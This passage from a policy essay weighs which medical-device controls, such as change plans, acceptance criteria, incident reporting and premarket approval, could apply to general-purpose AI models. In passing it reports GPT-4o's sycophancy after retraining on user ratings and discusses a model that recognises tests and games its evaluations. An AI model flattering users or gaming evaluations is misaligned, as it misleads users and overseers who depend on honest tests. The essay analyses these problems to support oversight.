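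By 21 August the pilot had four participants. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that one of them, Limbic, is developing an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety. Another, SonderMind, offers an app for use alongside therapy or medication. According to MedTech Dive, people experiencing suicidality, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder shouldn't use the app.

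Limbic's product is the harder test of the rule against serious risk. Some people with significant depression become suicidal during treatment, so excluding suicidal patients at the start isn't enough. The company needs to show how often its agent recognises a crisis during a call, and how quickly a person takes over.

TEMPO limits who can receive a device and requires the maker to collect data, so it is a real test of the exchange proposed in the discussion paper. But the maker proposes the performance goals, and the FDA's description of the pilot lists no result that would automatically remove a device. The agency may also waive its rules on informed consent and ethics review, which protected participants in the IDx-DR trial. A company that receives this waiver should still tell patients that the FDA hasn't established whether the device works.

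## Which device controls could be used for general-purpose models

A company that builds a medical device on a general-purpose model applies device controls to one product with one use. The lab that developed the model could apply some of the same controls to the model itself. How well each control would work depends on how much it assumes a limited set of uses, a product that stays the same between releases, and measurable harm.

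| Control | What it would add at a lab | What it assumes | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable requirements | A list of promised behaviours that have no test | A use specific enough to test | With changes |
| Maintained risk file | Ordinary harms as well as catastrophic ones | Uses that the lab can foresee | With changes |
| Preset acceptance criteria | A result that would hold back a release | A measurement the lab can trust | As it is for common behaviours; with changes for rare dangers |
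| Independent design review | A reviewer with no stake in the launch | Full access to the evidence | As it is |
| Change plan | Limits on what an update may alter | A stable product and predictable changes | With changes, for routine updates only |
| CAPA | Evidence that a fix worked | A cause that staff can find | Almost as it is |
| Incident reporting | Near misses from every lab | An agreed definition of a failure | With changes |
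| Authorization before sale | An outsider who can refuse | A bounded use, a stable product and measurable harm | Not for the whole model; possibly for a few severe dangers |

These judgments are based on device practice and a few well-documented failures at labs, which show where a control might have helped but not how often it would help.

### Review, corrective action and criteria

Independent design review needs the least adaptation, because a reviewer can ask why a team is overruling its testers regardless of the product's purpose. The lab has to choose someone competent who didn't work on the release, give that person the full test results, and record how the team answers each concern. OpenAI already has an internal group that reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities, so independent review would help most with ordinary updates.

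Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) is in one respect harder to apply to general-purpose models, because researchers often can't explain why a neural network learned an unwanted behavior. But a lab can usually find out why its tests missed the behavior, and it can check the fix on new cases. If the cause inside the model remains unknown, the lab should record this and add a safeguard that works whatever the cause.

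Writing down acceptance criteria before a test takes little extra work, because labs already run the tests. For rare catastrophes, the criterion can be based on the safeguards instead of a failure rate. For example, it could require that ten experts fail to get past the safeguards in 500 hours of trying.

Criteria also need protection from unannounced changes. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in labs' safety frameworks, describes one framework that had promised continued access for outside researchers and governments. A later version left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and the company didn't mention the change in the changelog or the announcement. Device makers already use document control, which requires someone to approve and date each new wording. A lab could do the same and publish the differences between versions.

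A criterion also needs a date for testing the model against it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework zero for evaluation frequency. The company had written only that it "typically" repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training.

### Requirements, risks and incidents

A lab can start a traceability matrix with its absolute bans and the requirements for its own products. The matrix must also identify exactly which system each test covered, which is harder for a hosted model than for a device. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an API. All nine used dated or otherwise versioned names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one tested in the safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing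 the underlying model several times.

The study used only public information, so the labs may have better records internally. A useful matrix would list the model version, the system prompt, the safety filters and the rules that decide which model answers a question.

A lab's risk file could include every use above a set share of traffic, plus rarer uses where a single wrong answer can cause serious harm. If a service answers a billion messages a day and 0.1% are about medicine doses, it handles a million dosing messages a day, as many as the largest version of the imaginary dosing service. The lab would reopen an entry when the use it covers grows tenfold.

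Labs would need to define "incident" broadly enough to include near misses as well as catastrophes. Readers can't calculate an incident rate from the FDA's database, but labs could make this possible in their own reports by stating how many conversations or agent runs they searched.

Even without a new law, a lab may have a legal reason to adopt the cheaper controls. Kierans and colleagues point out that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a court held that a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver breached the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Tugs commonly went without one at the time. A court could reason similarly about a lab that skipped an inexpensive check.

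### A change plan for a chat model

Suppose a lab wants to retrain a chat model regularly on users' ratings, a signal that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. It could write the following plan before the first retraining. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, at most once a month. Ratings may supply at most a tenth of the total reward. |
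| Outside the plan | New tools, new kinds of input, or new rules for dangerous requests |
| Main test | Replay recent conversations with the old and new versions. Rule out a rise of 0.5 percentage points or more in sycophantic replies, from a baseline of 2%. |
| Fixed reference | Repeat the test against the version in use when the plan began |
| Testers' veto | Any two of ten testers from outside the team can stop the update |
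| Rollout | 1% of users for three days, 10% for four days, then everyone |
| Rollback trigger | Restore the old version if a daily sample shows a rise of more than 0.5 points |

The main test is a non-inferiority test, like the one for Fibresolve. If both versions have the same true rate *p* and the margin is *d*, the number of independent replies needed from each version is:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

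Here *z*₁ is 1.645, so a version that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing. *z*₂ is 0.842, so an unchanged version has an 80% chance of passing.

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 9,700

If the old version gives 194 sycophantic replies out of 9,700, the new one passes with 209 or fewer. An equally good version will fail one time in five, so the team will sometimes want to test again. With three attempts, a version that is worse by the full margin would have about a 14% chance of passing, up from 5% with one. The plan should therefore limit retests or make each one stricter.

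Replaying the same conversations with both versions can reduce the number of conversations needed. If half of the conversations that make one version sycophantic also make the other sycophantic, about 4,950 independent conversations are enough.

#### Who judges the replies?

A language model would probably grade the replies, and its mistakes affect how many replies the lab needs. Suppose it detects only half of all sycophantic replies and never flags a reply that isn't sycophantic. The 2% baseline would then be measured as 1%, and a real rise of 0.5 percentage points as 0.25. The lab would need about 19,600 replies per version for the same assurance.

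The grader may also share the model's blind spots. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence that even model graders from different model families can make the same errors. It notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans calls for test data kept away from developers but sets no validation threshold for such graders. For medical devices, it proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any change that a model grader selected. A lab developing a chat model could have people grade a random sample of the replies, including ones the grader had passed.

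#### Why the plan needs more than one test

A margin of 0.5 points allows almost one extra sycophantic reply in every 200, and the lab would have to justify that choice. The plan should also separately test conversations with users who seem deluded or suicidal, because an average can hide serious harm to a few people. To pass, the new version would have to give no dangerous encouragement in 3,000 such conversations.

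Testers can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, but giving each of them a veto could block too many good updates. If each of ten testers independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound update, at least one will object about 40% of the time, while two or more will object only about 9% of the time. To lift a veto, the team would have to measure the problem the testers describe and show the result to an independent reviewer.

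The staged rollout covers problems that the replay leaves out, such as flattery that builds up over a long conversation. Suppose the lab grades 10,000 replies from each version every day. If the versions are equally good, the rollback trigger will give a false alarm on about one day in 170. If the new version is one point worse, the trigger will detect it on the first day about 99% of the time.

When a lab updates a model, it can't promise that nothing else will change. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, tested whether updates to language models stay within a scope declared before training. For one common kind of update, meant to affect a single field or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared scope. Those tests mainly used multiple-choice questions.

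Open-ended chat was harder still, and no update passed the researchers' test. Processing requests in different batches was alone enough to change the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies. A change plan for chat can therefore limit specified behaviours, but it can't guarantee that all others stayed the same.

The plan also wouldn't suit a wholly new model, because the lab can't list its abilities in advance. Abraham and Bucknall propose new disclosure or evaluation when a system gains capabilities, its behaviour drifts, or the company changes a component. A lab could use the same three triggers to decide when an update no longer fits its plan.

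### Proposals to require approval

Authorization before sale depends on more assumptions than any other control. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests before a step such as release, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take that step. The tests and the regulator's power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Companies test more because the regulator's standard is likely to be higher than their own, and they behave well because they will soon need approval for another product.

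Carpenter and Ezell explain why this works for drugs and devices. The regulator can identify the product and its maker, knows most of the harms to look for, and can measure them in large samples. It can also see when a company is testing or selling the product. Frontier models fit these conditions badly. Fine-tuning a model or connecting it to tools can create what is arguably a new product, and some of its possible harms have no known probability. Testers also tend to examine dangers they have already imagined. For example, the stress tests banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

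Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. US drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect and remove products already on the market. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think reporting rules and better AI tests could similarly prepare for approval, but they acknowledge that gradual learning could fail if the first catastrophe is hard to recover from.

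#### How certification might work

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs.

1. A company that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power asks for permission before training. It forecasts the model's abilities and explains how it will protect the model from misuse and theft.
2. The company tests the model at intervals during training. If its abilities run far ahead of the forecast, the regulator can pause the work.
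3. While training continues, the company and the regulator agree on requirements for release and an experiment for each one.
4. The company runs the experiments after training, and the regulator checks the results.
5. If the model passes, the regulator specifies where the company may deploy it and with what safeguards. The regulator can later suspend or revoke the certificate.

The third step amounts to a traceability matrix that a regulator has agreed to. Aircraft rules can be very exact. For example, a two-engine aircraft must still be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. The FAA also added 32 special conditions for the unusual design of the Airbus A380.

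Nobody can yet write an equally complete list for a general-purpose model. *Certified Safe* classes this as a "deep" challenge, one that needs much more work before approval can succeed. The other deep challenges are proving that a model meets the list, preventing secret deployment, keeping the computing threshold up to date, and avoiding damage to America's lead in AI.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a narrower approval process, in which qualified third parties would test models above a computing threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Unlike the White House accord, his proposal would let the government block a release. Limiting approval to these dangers means that no one has to certify every use, which would be impossible. But the tests would not cover wrong medicine doses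 or sycophancy, so a lab would still need the other controls.

#### Approval without published criteria

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models after the US government imposed export controls on them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amounted to licensing without clear authority from Congress. It recommends that Congress allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review.

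The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval but considers this informal version worse in some ways. It complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. That is a strong argument for setting acceptance criteria in advance, whether or not one thinks a regulator should have a veto.

### When another company changes the model

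Approval of a lab's model may mean little if another company then removes the model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to deal with such changes.

Regulators could impose duties on the companies that modify models. But there are many such companies, and they may know too little about the original model to test it well. Regulators could instead require the original lab to restrict risky modifications, but no lab can foresee them all. They could also rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law, which would burden fewer companies but might leave serious risks uncontrolled.

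Williams, Schuett and Anderljung recommend guidance now and duties for the original labs once regulation is introduced. They would add duties for companies that modify the models only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This division is sensible, but it requires labs to share what they know with those companies. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the original provider must, where relevant, tell that company about known limitations and failures.

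### Objections to approval, and the replies

#### Delay and cost

People can die when approval delays something useful. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but not for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model often remains current.

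That contrast exaggerates the delay from regulation, because the drug figure starts at discovery and includes research the company would have to do anyway. The underlying objection is still sound. People blame a regulator for harm from a product it approved, but seldom notice the benefits lost while it waited. *Certified Safe* proposes planning the tests during training to reduce the delay. Change plans could let developers make routine updates without a new review.

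Large companies can also afford approval more easily than small ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would prompt accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. *Certified Safe* considers the burden on small companies manageable, because its scheme covers only very expensive training runs and fees could subsidise new entrants.

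This reply becomes weaker as training gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that training a model at its threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, would cost about $1 million by 2028. A fixed threshold would then cover many small companies, but raising it could exclude dangerous models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines frontier AI as systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. That would exempt older models, including any that can still help make a weapon, so the rules would need a separate test for dangerous abilities.

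#### Weak measurements

A regulator can't make a good decision from poor tests, but a requirement for approval could lead labs to produce evidence that doesn't yet exist. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes a precedent in drug regulation, where people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

This reply is convincing for harms such as wrong doses, which researchers can count if someone funds the study. It is much weaker for a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour. Rost argues that disclosure can overcome a company's secrecy but does much less when the system itself games the evaluation. More evidence of the same kind wouldn't solve that problem, so a regulator would have to rely partly on controls designed to work even if the tests missed something, such as limits on what the model can access.

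#### Models that a lab can't recall

If a lab publishes a model's weights, a regulator can revoke the model's certificate but can't remove the copies people have downloaded. The lab can't roll those copies back, and corrective action protects only people who choose to install the new version. Users can also remove the safeguards.

This is a reason to require stronger evidence before publishing weights than before offering the same model through an API. Testing should include versions with the safeguards removed and with extra training for dangerous tasks. The lab could first release the model in stages through an API, but a clean record there would be little evidence of what people could do with unrestricted copies.

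#### Danger before release

A decision at the point of sale comes too late to prevent harm that the model causes inside the lab. Kierans and colleagues warn that labs may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, with broad permissions and where no outside regulator can see them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of large training runs, then provide a risk assessment, and eventually seek approval before training. The scheme in *Certified Safe* begins with approval to train. Data centres make large training runs fairly easy to detect, but a lab quietly using a finished model is much harder to detect. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends protection for whistleblowers, citing the Volkswagen employee who told regulators about software that cheated emissions tests. A lab could meanwhile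 apply its release criteria to internal use, with separate limits on the model's permissions.

Premarket approval also faces a constitutional objection in the US. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech resembles an unlawful restraint on speech before publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that approval could survive such a challenge because its procedures would protect developers. Approval limited to a few physical dangers would probably be easier to defend than a general judgment about whether a model's answers are acceptable.

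### What device makers could take from labs

A device maker could replay recent real use before each update, as OpenAI does with Deployment Simulation. To test an update on current patients and equipment, the maker of the sepsis program could run the old and new versions on last month's records from every hospital that uses it. Hospitals could run the comparison on their own computers and return only the counts, which would reduce the need to share patient records.

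Usama and Qadir had developers declare in advance where an update could change a model's decisions, then counted the decisions that changed everywhere else. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it only compares the old version's decisions with the new version's. They also trained some updates to preserve the old model's decisions outside the declared area. For those updates, a few hundred to a few thousand examples were enough to show that fewer than 5% of outside decisions had changed. The method may suit devices better than chatbots, because many devices produce a clear decision.

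A sepsis program would need a stricter limit. If it flags 3% of patients, a new version could drop every alert and still change only 3% of decisions. The maker should count changes separately for patients the old version flagged and patients it didn't. Doctors would then have to check whether the changes were improvements.

Device makers could also search their records for failures instead of waiting for complaints, as Anthropic did across hundreds of millions of transcripts. For the sepsis program, a weekly search could find patients who went to intensive care without an earlier alert. The maker would need the hospitals' help to learn which of those patients had sepsis.

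A device maker could publish a full account of a failure, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update, so that other makers can test for the same failure. The account would leave out patient details.

Device makers could prepare for a quick rollback. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because it controlled the servers. A maker whose software runs in fifty hospitals may need much longer, so it should rehearse and time a rollback before relying on it as a risk control.
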